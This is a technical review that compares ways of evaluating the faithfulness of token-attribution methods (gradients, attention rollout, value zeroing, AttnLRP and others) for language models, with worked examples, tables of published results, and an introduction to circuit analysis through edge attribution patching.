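DeYoung and colleagues introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency in 2020. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive, which falls to 0.30 without the two highest-scoring words and to 0.85 with only those two. Comprehensiveness is the drop from removing the words, 0.60, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop from keeping only those words, 0.05, and should be small. But a small drop means little if the classifier also gives an empty text 0.88, so Carton and colleagues proposed comparing the result with the output for an empty text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions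 with Controlled Retained Information* adds that such measures can be unfair to methods when their scores cause different amounts of information to be lost.

Sarpong and Commey recommend a check, devised by Adebayo and colleagues, that replaces the model's trained weights with random ones and recomputes the attribution scores. If the scores hardly change, they cannot explain what the model learned. The parser in the table would fail this check, and guided backpropagation, a variant of gradient attribution, did fail it. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because scores can depend on the weights and still be wrong.

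Researchers can also improve on cue words by making sure that the model uses them. Bastings and colleagues inserted artificial shortcut words into training data, verified that the trained model relied on them, and checked whether attribution methods ranked those words near the top. Like Jumelet and Zuidema's grey-box models, this gives researchers an answer that does not depend on intuition. However, a method that finds a single inserted word may still miss evidence spread over a sentence.

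### Why two valid tests can prefer different scores

Tests can disagree even if the model behaves sensibly on every altered text. Yeh and colleagues' infidelity measure makes this easy to see. If x is the input, I the change subtracted from it, f the model and φ the list of scores, then

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

The first term is the fall in output that the scores predict, and the second is the fall that occurs. Lower values are better.

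Suppose a model outputs 1 if its input contains at least one of the words "great" and "superb", and 0 otherwise. For a review that contains both, blank-out gives each word a score of 0, and the Shapley value gives each ½.

| Words removed | Actual fall | Squared error of (0, 0) | Squared error of (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Blank-out's scores are perfect if we remove one word at a time, while the Shapley values are perfect if we always remove both words. If we remove "great", "superb" and the pair equally often, the best possible scores are ⅓ each, which neither method gives. Yeh and colleagues derived the best scores for any choice of removals, so that choice partly determines which method does best.

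*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes infidelity in terms of three choices: which altered inputs to use, how to judge the explanation on each, and how to combine the judgements. Two studies can use the same name for a test and still differ in all three. Sarpong and Commey report that Tomsett and colleagues found that popular faithfulness measures correlate only weakly, and that the method ranked highest by one is often ranked lowest by another.

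### From 0.71 to −0.10

Such conflicts are hard to resolve. For example, attention rollout's correlation with blank-out was 0.71 in Abnar and Zuidema's experiment and −0.10 in Mohebbi and colleagues'. Both experiments concerned grammatical number, but they differed in many other details.

| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | encoder with 6 layers and 8 heads per layer | BERT with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer |
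| Training | verb number only | general text, with a second version fine-tuned on agreement |
| Input | the sentence up to the verb | a whole sentence with one word masked |
| Task | verb number | number of verbs, determiners and reflexive pronouns |
| Position explained | CLS | the mask |
| Output | probability of the correct number | probability of the correct word against one alternative |
| Replacement for a blanked word | unknown-word token | unknown-word token |
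| Residual connection in rollout | weight of one half | not stated |
| Correlation | 0.71 | −0.10, or −0.07 after fine-tuning |

The outputs and the replacement token are similar, so they are unlikely to explain the gap by themselves, although one model may have handled unknown words better than the other. Fine-tuning BERT on agreement changed the correlation by only 0.03, so lack of practice on the task isn't the whole explanation either. Training could still matter, because a fine-tuned BERT keeps most of what it learned from general text, whereas the small encoder learned only verb number. The small encoder's raw attention in the first layer already agreed well with blank-out, which gave rollout good weights to build on.

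The 2023 experiment shows that attention weights are part of the problem. Mohebbi and colleagues kept the model, sentences and blank-out scores the same and changed only the scores they combined by rollout. Norm-based scores raised the correlation to 0.19, and value zeroing raised it to 0.26. The gradient-based methods, which do not use rollout, did no better, so the remaining gap to 0.71 may come from the model or the test rather than attention.

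Depth, the residual connection, the choice of CLS or the mask, and the type of sentence could each also have lowered the correlation, and the papers' results don't separate their effects. With a residual weight of one half, a path in rollout passes through an average of three attention steps in a six-layer model and six in a twelve-layer one. If the 2023 version omitted the residual connection, every path passed through twelve. Abnar and Zuidema's weak result for DistilBERT hints that rollout works less well on pretrained models, but that test also used a different task and a different standard.

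Applying rollout to BERT with and without the residual connection would help, as would training the small encoder to fill in masks in the 2023 sentences. Until those experiments are done, neither number can be quoted as the faithfulness of rollout in general.

### Gradients as the standard and as the method on trial

Jain and Wallace, Abnar and Zuidema, and Modarressi and colleagues all judged attention-based scores partly by their agreement with gradients. Mohebbi and colleagues object that gradient methods often disagree with one another and are therefore a doubtful standard. In their blank-out test, input × gradient scored only 0.11 on pre-trained BERT.

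If one method's rankings correlate with a second's, and the second's with a third's, the first and third need not correlate. Suppose that, for one sentence, a new method's ranking correlates with the gradients' ranking at 0.70, and the gradients' ranking correlates with blank-out's at 0.11. The new method's correlation with blank-out could then be anything from about −0.63 to 0.79. In practice, GlobEnc agreed with gradients but not with blank-out.

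Using blank-out instead of gradients as the standard is still partly circular, because blank-out is also an attribution method. Value zeroing works by removal too, which may partly explain why it agrees with blank-out. One advantage of blank-out as a standard is that it directly measures how the output changes when a particular token replaces a word. That measurement is exact, but people usually want to know something broader than the effect of one replacement.

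Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, since they may be measuring different things. Sarpong and Commey suggest checking first that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, then comparing their baselines and approximation errors. The disagreement is substantive only if all of these match. A comparison of attention with gradients fails the first check, because attention weights do not explain any particular output.

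### Texts the model has never seen the like of

Hooker and colleagues retrained the model to try to separate the effect of losing a word from the effect of unfamiliar input. Their method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), masks the parts of every training example that an attribution method scores highest, trains a new model on the result and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random masking. Because the new model was trained on masked inputs, their unfamiliarity no longer explains a drop in accuracy. But the new model may have learned to use evidence that the original ignored. ROAR therefore tests which parts of the data are useful for a task, which is only indirect evidence of what the original model used. It also takes too much computation for large language models.

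In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) left the model unchanged and made the altered texts more natural. They tested Gemma-2b, a decoder with about 2 billion parameters, on film reviews and news articles, using both a version fine-tuned for each dataset and the general version trained to follow instructions.

1. An attribution method scores the words that made the model prefer its chosen label to the second most likely one.
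2. The researchers mask the highest-scoring 10 per cent of tokens.
3. A second language model, the editor, fills the gaps with text that should fit the other label.
4. If the prediction does not change, they mask another 10 per cent, up to a maximum of 50.

The researchers trained two Pythia models and GPT-J as editors that fill gaps in texts with a given label. The better a method finds the words that matter, the fewer tokens the editor should need to change.

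To check whether the edited texts looked natural, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured the probability the model assigned to each one. They counted a text as unusual if it was less probable than 99 per cent of a sample of original texts. For the instruction-following model on short film reviews, with words chosen by gradient size, 97.5 per cent of texts were unusual after the words were replaced with unknown-word tokens, 94.8 per cent after they were masked, and 19.9 per cent after they were deleted. With the three editors, between 1.4 and 8.3 per cent were unusual.

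For the fine-tuned model, at most 2.3 per cent of texts counted as unusual, whichever replacement was used. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to corrupted text. But this measure may be poor at detecting odd text in a fine-tuned model, because at most 0.5 per cent of texts full of mask tokens counted as unusual, a lower rate than for the original sentences.

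The table shows the average percentage of tokens masked when the smaller Pythia model was the editor. Lower is better, and texts whose label never changed count as 50%.

| Method | Fine-tuned: short reviews | Fine-tuned: long reviews | Fine-tuned: news | Instruct: short reviews | Instruct: long reviews | Instruct: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
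| Input × gradient | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Erasing one token at a time | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
| KernelSHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

With the fine-tuned model, gradient size and erasure clearly beat random selection on film reviews. With the instruction-following model, the advantage shrinks to a few points, and on news no method consistently beats random selection. An attribution method that works on a model trained for one task may therefore work poorly on a general one.

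The poor results for integrated gradients and KernelSHAP may also come from how the scores were computed. Integrated gradients used only five steps along its path, and for both methods the researchers scaled the scores for each label to the same total length before subtracting them. If two tokens score (10, 0) for the chosen label and (1, 0) for the alternative, both lists become (1, 0) and the difference is zero, although the first token strongly favours the chosen label. The gradient-based scores in the first two rows avoid this problem because they come from the gradient of the difference between the model's outputs for the two labels.

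The three editors gave similar rankings of the methods for both versions of Gemma, while rankings based on deletion or special tokens varied much more for the instruction-following version. This consistency is encouraging, but the editors had similar training and could share a bias. For example, an editor could reverse the meaning of "a clear triumph" by changing "clear" to "hollow", even if the model had relied entirely on "triumph". A method that highlighted "clear" would then score well because it found a convenient place to edit. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that editors may exploit a model's shortcuts. They tested only classification and did not include rollout or value zeroing.

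### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Better tests cannot help if a method's scores lack the information that a user wants. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this happens with a widely used class of methods. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
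- **Linearity.** If the model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, have both properties. The user wants to know how the output changes when one input varies within a range around its current value. The proof requires that the input can vary continuously over this range, that the baseline includes values outside it, and that the class of possible models includes certain piecewise linear functions. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition.

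For example, suppose two models each take a single input x, with a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1. The first model is f(x) = x. The second rises linearly from 0 to 1.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls linearly to 1 at x = 1. Both outputs are 1 higher than at the baseline, so completeness gives the input a score of 1 in both models. Yet a small increase in x raises the first output and lowers the second. The score doesn't show this difference, but the plain gradient does, because it is 1 in the first model and −1 in the second.

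The general result applies to any two behaviours the user wants to tell apart. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct verdict over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity the lowest over all models with the second. For any rule that uses only the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already achieves equality, with 0.5 for each. So the scores are not guaranteed to beat guessing, though they may do so on a particular trained model. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks on five tabular and three image datasets, but no text datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Gradients sometimes did much better on tables but not on images.

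Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can have all of a small set of desirable properties, so disagreement between methods is unavoidable. That is broader than what Bilodeau and colleagues proved. They showed that plain gradients always succeed at one task, detecting whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change.

The theorem is also hard to apply to words. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values, but a word that is either present or replaced by its baseline has only two. If we ask what happens when the baseline replaces the word, the baseline is no longer outside the range of interest. Complete scores can still mislead here, as the Shapley values for "great" and "superb" did when we removed one word, but that is because the words interact, not because of the theorem.

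The theorem does not apply to rollout, value zeroing or attention flow because none of them is complete, meaning their scores do not add up to a change in the model's output. Rollout's scores sum to 1 whatever the model outputs, and value zeroing measures distances between internal vectors. Attention flow is not complete even if its scores are Shapley values of a flow network.

Attention rollout, attention flow and value zeroing cannot show whether a word supported a prediction or opposed it. Suppose we swap the labels "singular" and "plural" on the classifier of Abnar and Zuidema's encoder. Every prediction reverses, but the attention weights and internal vectors stay the same, so the scores from all three methods do too.

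*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) separately claims that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. If two features carry the same information, equally accurate models may rely on different ones. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between models, so it cannot be stable. This is a greater obstacle to drawing conclusions about a dataset or a whole class of models than to explaining a single language model with fixed weights.

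### Tests for a stated question

The best reply to these results is that people rarely need a score that answers every question. Bilodeau and colleagues say this themselves, and recommend defining the task and then querying the model directly. Suppose we want to know whether changing an input by up to 5 per cent can change the output by more than 1 per cent, and we assume the output never changes faster than the input. By their formula, five random trials have about a 92 per cent chance of detecting such an effect in one input, and never report an effect that doesn't exist. When ten inputs vary together, it takes about 20,000 trials to raise the chance of detection above 90 per cent.

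*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a given model, a stated set of interventions and a tolerance. An attribution is faithful only if its scores predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance and the model was trained to handle the altered inputs. The paper concludes that gradient methods fail the first condition and perturbation methods fail the second. This conclusion is too broad under the paper's own definition, because gradients do predict the effects of small enough changes and some models were trained on masked text.

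A test can rank attribution methods fairly once we have decided what question they should answer. If we want to know which sentence of a document an answer depended on, we can remove sentences and compare the changes in the answer with the attribution scores. If we want to know which words would have to change for a different label, natural edits are a better test. If we want to know how layer 4 mixes context, the test has to intervene in layer 4, and a low correlation with the final output is not by itself evidence against a method.

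In many of these cases, the test already answers the question for the texts we run it on. An attribution method is then useful if it predicts the answer for new texts with less computation. AT2 did this by learning from removals which attention heads were reliable. We have to check such a method's accuracy on new texts with further removals, especially when the model or the type of text changes.

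## Do these methods beat gradient-based attribution on current models?

These methods do not consistently beat gradient-based attribution. Value zeroing's lead over the gradient-based methods in 2023 was small and was measured on BERT, an encoder released in 2018. In later comparisons on decoders and translation models, value zeroing ranked anywhere from first to below random scores, depending on the test.

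*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, by Xin Huang and Antoni Chan of City University of Hong Kong, evaluates attributions for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. These are small open models from 2024, so even this comparison uses models quite different from the largest ones of 2026. The paper uses five datasets: long film reviews (IMDb), single sentences from reviews (SST2), yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), questions about why things happen in a story (TellMeWhy) and Wikipedia biographies that the model continues (WikiBio).

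### A test that rewarded keeping more words

Zhao and Shan proposed softer versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency in 2024. They scale each word's attribution score to between 0 and 1 and use it as the probability of keeping that word, instead of removing the top-scoring words outright. They replace the input vectors of dropped words with zeros. They then measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

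Let D₀ be the distance when zeros replace the whole input, D_keep the distance when high-scoring words tend to stay, and D_drop the distance when high-scoring words tend to go. Then

sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D_keep) / D₀

comprehensiveness = D_drop / D₀

Higher is better for both scores. If D₀ is 0.8, D_keep is 0.2 and D_drop is 0.6, both scores are 0.75. Comprehensiveness can exceed 1 because a partly erased text sometimes changes the model's output more than an empty one does.

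Huang and Chan noticed that a method that gives words higher scores on average keeps more of them, which improves its sufficiency score whether or not they are the right words. On IMDb with Llama, random scores kept about 80 words on average, the gradient-based methods 18 to 21, raw attention 17 and value zeroing 8. Random scores also had a sufficiency of 0.132, compared with 0.091 for the best established method and 0.032 for value zeroing.

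Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. Suppose method A scores four words (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and method B scores them (0.64, 0.16, 0.16, 0.16). B's scores are A's scores squared, so the two methods differ only in scale, but the original test would keep 2 words for A and 1.12 for B. With π = 0.5, A needs α = 1 and B needs α = ½, which makes the two lists identical. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

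The correction equalises the number of words kept but not how the scores are distributed. The lists (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.95, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35) have the same average and ranking, but the second keeps the top word more often. Huang and Chan intend this because they want scores to work as calibrated probabilities of importance. Value zeroing's scores are cosine distances and were not designed to be probabilities of keeping a word.

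### Opposite verdicts on the same models

Huang and Chan also propose a method of their own, Grad-ELLM, and so they are judging a competitor with a test they designed. For each layer, Grad-ELLM takes the gradient of the next token's score with respect to the output of the attention step. It multiplies this gradient by each token's weighted value vector, adds up the dimensions and sets negative totals to zero. In the earlier one-layer example, the attention weights were 0.7 and 0.3 and the value vectors were (1, 0) and (0, 2). If the gradient is (2, −1), token 1 gets 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and token 2 gets 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6, which becomes 0. Value zeroing gave the same tokens 0.57 and 0.43, because it measures how far each one moves the vector and ignores whether the movement helps the prediction. (The real Grad-ELLM replaces the attention weights with a flatter version of them, which spreads its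 scores over more words.)

The first version of the paper reports the corrected measures alongside a plain deletion test on the two film-review datasets. This test removes tokens in order of their scores, 5 per cent at a time, and records how often the predicted label changes. Higher values are better in every column.

| Method | Llama: sufficiency | Llama: comprehensiveness | Llama: deletion | Mistral: sufficiency | Mistral: comprehensiveness | Mistral: deletion |
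|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.278 | 0.430 | 0.313 | 0.307 | 0.354 | 0.335 |
| Saliency | 0.339 | 0.756 | 0.234 | 0.348 | 0.405 | 0.257 |
| Input × gradient | 0.329 | 0.974 | 0.266 | 0.334 | 0.401 | 0.260 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.339 | 0.906 | 0.265 | 0.335 | 0.399 | 0.261 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.331 | 0.872 | 0.242 | 0.310 | 0.373 | 0.258 |
| Value zeroing | 0.221 | 0.706 | 0.324 | 0.237 | 0.249 | 0.316 |
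| Grad-ELLM | 0.401 | 1.115 | 0.288 | 0.383 | 0.491 | 0.297 |
| Random | 0.379 | 1.078 | 0.249 | 0.333 | 0.548 | 0.249 |

On deletion, value zeroing and attention clearly beat the gradient-based methods, which do little better than random. On the soft measures, value zeroing comes last in three of the four columns. Its 0.706 for comprehensiveness on Llama comes mostly from the biographies, where it scored 2.396. It averaged 0.28 on the other four datasets.

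I put more weight on the deletion results because random scores do so well on the soft measures. Random scores contain no information about the text, yet they beat every established method on comprehensiveness on both models. Huang and Chan suggested that Mistral spreads its attention more evenly than Llama, so random removals disrupt it more. That can't fully explain the result, since random scores came second on Llama too. However, the deletion test covers only sentiment, with a one-word answer, and it removes tokens outright, which creates the odd inputs that the soft measures were meant to avoid.

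The results differ in the revised version of the paper, where no method dominates on sufficiency and random scores generally do poorly. Grad-ELLM remains strong on comprehensiveness, but value zeroing still scores slightly below random on that measure for one of the two models, apparently Llama (0.766 against 0.779). The gap is too small to mean much by itself, but a method that finds the important words should clearly beat random scores. The change in results between versions is another reason to treat the soft measures with caution.

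### Holding attention fixed

Setting a word's vector to zero also changes how the model attends to the remaining words. Value zeroing deliberately excludes these changes, so the standard test scores it partly on an effect it was not designed to measure. In an appendix to the revised version, Huang and Chan store the attention weights from the intact text and reuse them for every altered text. They describe this as a test of what a word's content contributed under the original attention pattern. This is much closer to what value zeroing measures, although the test erases a word from the input onwards, while value zeroing erases it in one layer at a time.

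The table gives the results for Mistral, including those for ReAGent, which replaces words with plausible alternatives. The last column averages comprehensiveness without SST2, where random scores reached 1.031 and distorted the overall average.

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Comprehensiveness without SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.542 | 0.609 | 0.58 |
| Saliency | 0.553 | 0.644 | 0.58 |
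| Input × gradient | 0.551 | 0.611 | 0.58 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.551 | 0.609 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.56 |
| Value zeroing | 0.533 | 0.609 | 0.58 |
| ReAGent | 0.487 | 0.622 | 0.46 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.527 | 0.664 | 0.56 |
| Random | 0.476 | 0.602 | 0.49 |

Value zeroing now does better than random on sufficiency and, without SST2, on comprehensiveness. It roughly matches the gradient-based methods but does not beat them. It did best when the model writes freely. Its comprehensiveness on the biographies was 0.686, the highest of any method (saliency had 0.616), and on the story questions it was 0.817, second to Grad-ELLM's 0.825. On the yes/no questions it scored 0.435, below the 0.460 for random scores. Grad-ELLM's overall lead on comprehensiveness comes from SST2, which also favours random scores.

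Most of value zeroing's disadvantage disappears in a fairer test. But that test gives no reason to do the extra computation value zeroing requires when a gradient would work as well, except perhaps for generated text.

### Can an attribution map teach another model to translate?

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, by Aria Nourbakhsh and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg, evaluates attribution methods without removing words. It judges each method by how much its scores help a student model imitate a teacher model.

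1. Inseq computes a map for each pair of sentences, with a score for every combination of source and target token. The teachers are Marian-MT, with about 74 million parameters, and mBART, with 610 million.
2. An untrained student with Marian-MT's architecture learns to translate from 220,000 sentence pairs. In each attention head of its encoder, the map modifies the attention scores before softmax.
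3. At test time the student receives a new source sentence together with its map, and the researchers measure how closely its translation matches the target.

They tried adding the map to the attention scores, averaging the two, multiplying them, and replacing the scores with the map. Multiplying worked best. The table shows BLEU scores for German-to-English translation. BLEU measures overlapping word sequences and has a maximum of 100. In the last column, the student has to reproduce the teacher's translation instead of a human one.

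| Map given to the student | Human translation, Marian-MT maps | Human translation, mBART maps | Marian-MT's translation, Marian-MT maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 26.1 | 54.6 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 24.9 | 59.7 |
| Input × gradient | 33.7 | 28.2 | 66.5 |
| Saliency | 33.8 | 28.4 | 66.6 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 28.4 | 66.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 28.8 | 67.3 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 37.7 | 32.2 | 70.0 |
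| Attention | 45.8 | 39.0 | 75.4 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 51.4 | 74.2 |

Attention and value zeroing also led for French and Arabic. Computing the map requires the target translation, so these gains can't be used to improve translation in practice. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the map as a kind of memory from which the student can reconstruct the target.

The third-best method, layer gradient × activation, applies input × gradient to a hidden layer, here the last layer of the encoder. Using that layer instead of the input adds about 4 points with either teacher's maps. The other gradient-based maps all come from the first layer, while attention and value zeroing average over all layers. Part of the advantage of attention and value zeroing may therefore come from the choice of layers.

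Nourbakhsh and colleagues found evidence that putting a map into an attention mechanism favours maps that resemble attention. They trained a small transformer, the Attributor, to predict each method's maps from the sentence pairs, and measured how often it picked the same top three source tokens. The methods whose maps it reproduced best also helped the student most, with correlations of about 0.88 to 0.97 across the methods. They conclude that a map is useful largely because a transformer could have produced it. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because there were only eight methods and attention and value zeroing were far ahead of most others, but it does suggest that the test measures how well a map suits the student.

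But a map doesn't help just because it resembles attention. Random maps lowered the German score to 23.0, and maps with high values near the diagonal lowered it to 21.6. mBART's real attention puts most of its weight on the last source token, and adding it to the student's attention scores reduced BLEU by 1.1 points. Adding the value zeroing map from the same teacher raised BLEU by 17.3 points. In this experiment, at least, value zeroing corrected a known fault of attention weights.

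The maps from attention and value zeroing helped enormously in the encoder, where source tokens attend only to one another, but usually made German and French translations worse in cross-attention, where the decoder attends to the source. This is also surprising, because a map between source and target tokens fits cross-attention more naturally. The maps may help in the encoder by giving the student information about which source words the translation will use, and in what order. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the maps fail in cross-attention because each one fits only one target sentence, so it misleads the student once the student's own translation differs from that sentence.

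An attribution map can help a student translate without being faithful to the teacher. Suppose someone made the maps from a bilingual dictionary, without running the teacher, by linking each English word to its German counterpart. A student could probably translate much better with these maps, even though they would contain no information about how the teacher worked. Using the teacher's own translations as the target makes the test more relevant to the teacher's behaviour, but the dictionary maps could still pass it. The results are better evidence that attention and value zeroing recover word correspondences than that they are more faithful than gradients.

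### Relevance propagation

Neither comparison includes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), probably the strongest backward-pass rival. LRP passes the output score back through the network, and each unit divides the share it receives among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit's value of 5 came from contributions of 2 and 3, those inputs receive two fifths and three fifths of its share. Sarpong and Commey class this as attribution by a conservation rule, because its assumptions lie in how it distributes a fixed quantity. They also note that on simple networks without intercepts, a common version of LRP gives the same scores as input × gradient. LRP can therefore only do better than input × gradient where the network has other kinds of steps.

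Attention in a transformer multiplies an attention weight by a value vector, and both depend on the input. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, the contribution is 2. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 2 for each, a total of 4, which is twice the actual contribution. AttnLRP, an attention-aware version of layer-wise relevance propagation, assigns half the contribution to each factor and adds rules for softmax and normalisation. Unlike value zeroing, it also credits a token for influencing where the model attends. Like a gradient, it explains a particular output.

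The best evidence for AttnLRP so far comes from the image attribution test by Kang, Han and colleagues, described earlier, on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. AttnLRP predicted the effects of random removals better than input gradients did, and it ran slightly faster. That makes it a better default than a plain gradient for this model, but the test only scored regions of an image. A direct comparison of AttnLRP with value zeroing on text would be more useful than more tests against saliency and integrated gradients.

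### Rollout on images

Attention rollout is also used in computer vision, where a transformer divides an image into patches and treats each as a token. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) tested rollout on maps of defects in semiconductor wafers. They paired a small vision transformer with rollout, and three other networks with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method that highlights areas of a network's last feature map. They erased pixels from most to least important and measured the area under the model's confidence curve. A low area means confidence fell quickly.

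Rollout scored 0.211 and Grad-CAM 0.432 to 0.525, but the methods were applied to different networks. One of the three networks, Swin-Tiny, has a final feature map of only 2 × 2 cells for these images, so Grad-CAM could hardly localize a small defect, whereas rollout's map had 256 patches.

Jia and colleagues ran two checks that limit what the result can support. RISE, which masks random parts of the image and needs no access to the network's internals, reached about 0.1 on all four networks. The networks themselves were therefore not the main cause of the gap, and rollout was far from the best explanation method available. When the researchers blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero, the order of the networks reversed. After an exploratory test of pretrained networks on photographs of industrial products, they also concluded that the results depend on the dataset and the task.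 They treat faithfulness as a joint property of the model, the explanation method and how the input is altered.

### What each method costs

For a prompt of 500 tokens, value zeroing takes about as much computation as 500 ordinary runs of the model, but the resulting scores can be used to explain any output at a given position. Gradient-based attribution takes one forward and one backward pass, plus another backward pass for each additional output.

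The table compares the methods for a single prediction. ContextCite stands for methods that fit scores to the effects of many random removals.

| Method | Computation | Access needed | Question it answers | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | one forward pass | attention weights | Where did this layer attend? | Best deletion score on Mistral |
| Attention rollout | one forward pass and one matrix product per layer | attention weights | Which inputs could attention have carried to this position? | Correlation of 0.71 with blank-out in a small agreement model, but −0.10 in BERT |
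| Attention flow | one forward pass and a maximum-flow problem for each input | attention weights | How much could attention carry from each input? | Correlation of 0.70 with blank-out in the same small model |
| Value zeroing | about n forward passes | internal vectors | Whose content changed this token's vector in this layer? | Highest correlation with blank-out in BERT; best deletion score on Llama |
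| Saliency, input × gradient | one forward and one backward pass | weights | Which inputs would change this output if they changed slightly? | Saliency clearly beat random selection on film reviews for a fine-tuned Gemma |
| Integrated gradients | a forward and backward pass per step, from 5 to 300 steps in the studies above | weights | How does the change from a baseline divide among the inputs? | Most helpful first-layer gradient map for the German translation student |
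| AttnLRP | one forward and one backward pass | weights | How does this output score divide among the inputs? | Predicted image removals better than gradients on Qwen3-VL |
| Grad-ELLM | one forward and one backward pass | weights | Which tokens' content raised this output score through attention? | Highest average comprehensiveness on Mistral with fixed attention, in its developers' own test |
| ContextCite | 32 or more forward passes on shortened texts | probability of a given text | Which parts of the context does this statement depend on? | Matched or beat attention and gradients at predicting the effect of removals |

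## What does circuit analysis explain that token attribution does not?

After "The keys on the cabinet", a language model should prefer "are" to "is". Token attribution can show that this preference depends on "keys", but not how the information that "keys" is plural reached the position where the model predicts the verb. Circuit analysis looks for that route. In an invented example, the circuit might consist of a feed-forward network in layer 1 that marks "keys" as plural, an attention head in layer 6 that copies this mark to the last position, and a feed-forward network in layer 10 that raises the scores of plural verbs.

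The route matters because two models can rely on the same word for different reasons. The head in one model might attend to the subject, and the head in another to the first noun. Both would attend to "keys" here, so the attributions could be identical. But after "Near the cabinets, the key", the second model would wrongly predict a plural verb. Once researchers know which head to examine, they can test which rule it follows.

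### From patching to gradients

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, treat a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward networks. (Hanna and Pezzelle worked at the ILLC in Amsterdam.) Each node adds up the outputs of all earlier nodes, so an edge runs from every node to every later one. Activation patching measures how much one part of this graph matters:

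1. Run the model on "The keys on the cabinet" and record its preference M = p(are) − p(is). Suppose M is 0.7.
2. Run it on "The key on the cabinet", where M is −0.6, and store all the activations.
3. Run the first sentence again, but replace one activation with the stored one.
4. Record how far M falls. If it falls to 0.3, the effect of that activation is 0.4.

The two sentences differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. A head that only helps the model predict that a verb comes next should behave the same way in both, so patching it has little effect. Researchers test a single edge by changing what one node receives from another and leaving the other edges unchanged. GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, has 32,491 edges, and each test requires a new run.

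Edge attribution patching estimates all these effects with two forward passes and one backward pass. If z is the activation on an edge in the original sentence, z′ the activation in the altered one and L = −M, the estimated effect is

(z′ − z) · ∇L

where the gradient is with respect to the input of the receiving node. This is essentially input × gradient applied inside the model, with the altered sentence as the baseline, and it fails in the same way when a gradient is flat. Take the earlier toy model with L = −min(z, 1), z = 2 and z′ = 0. Patching raises L from −1 to 0, so the true effect is 1, but the gradient at z = 2 is zero and so is the estimate.

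Hanna and colleagues borrowed the remedy from input attribution too. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over m mixtures of the two inputs:

(z′ − z) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∇L(input k/m of the way from the altered sentence to the original)

With m = 5, the toy model's gradient is −1 at z = 0.4 and 0.8, and 0 at 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The average is −0.4, and multiplying it by z′ − z = −2 gives 0.8, much closer to the true effect of 1. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient changes.

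### Testing a circuit

After scoring the edges, researchers keep the most important ones as the circuit. They then run the original sentence with activations from the altered sentence on every edge outside the circuit. If b is the full model's M on the original sentence, b′ its M on the altered one and m the circuit's M, then

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

In the example, a circuit with M = 0.57 has a faithfulness of (0.57 + 0.6)/(0.7 + 0.6) = 0.9. The faithfulness test resembles the sufficiency test for token attributions, except that it keeps selected edges instead of selected words. It tests only the choice of edges, so a researcher can find a faithful circuit and still misdescribe what its heads do.

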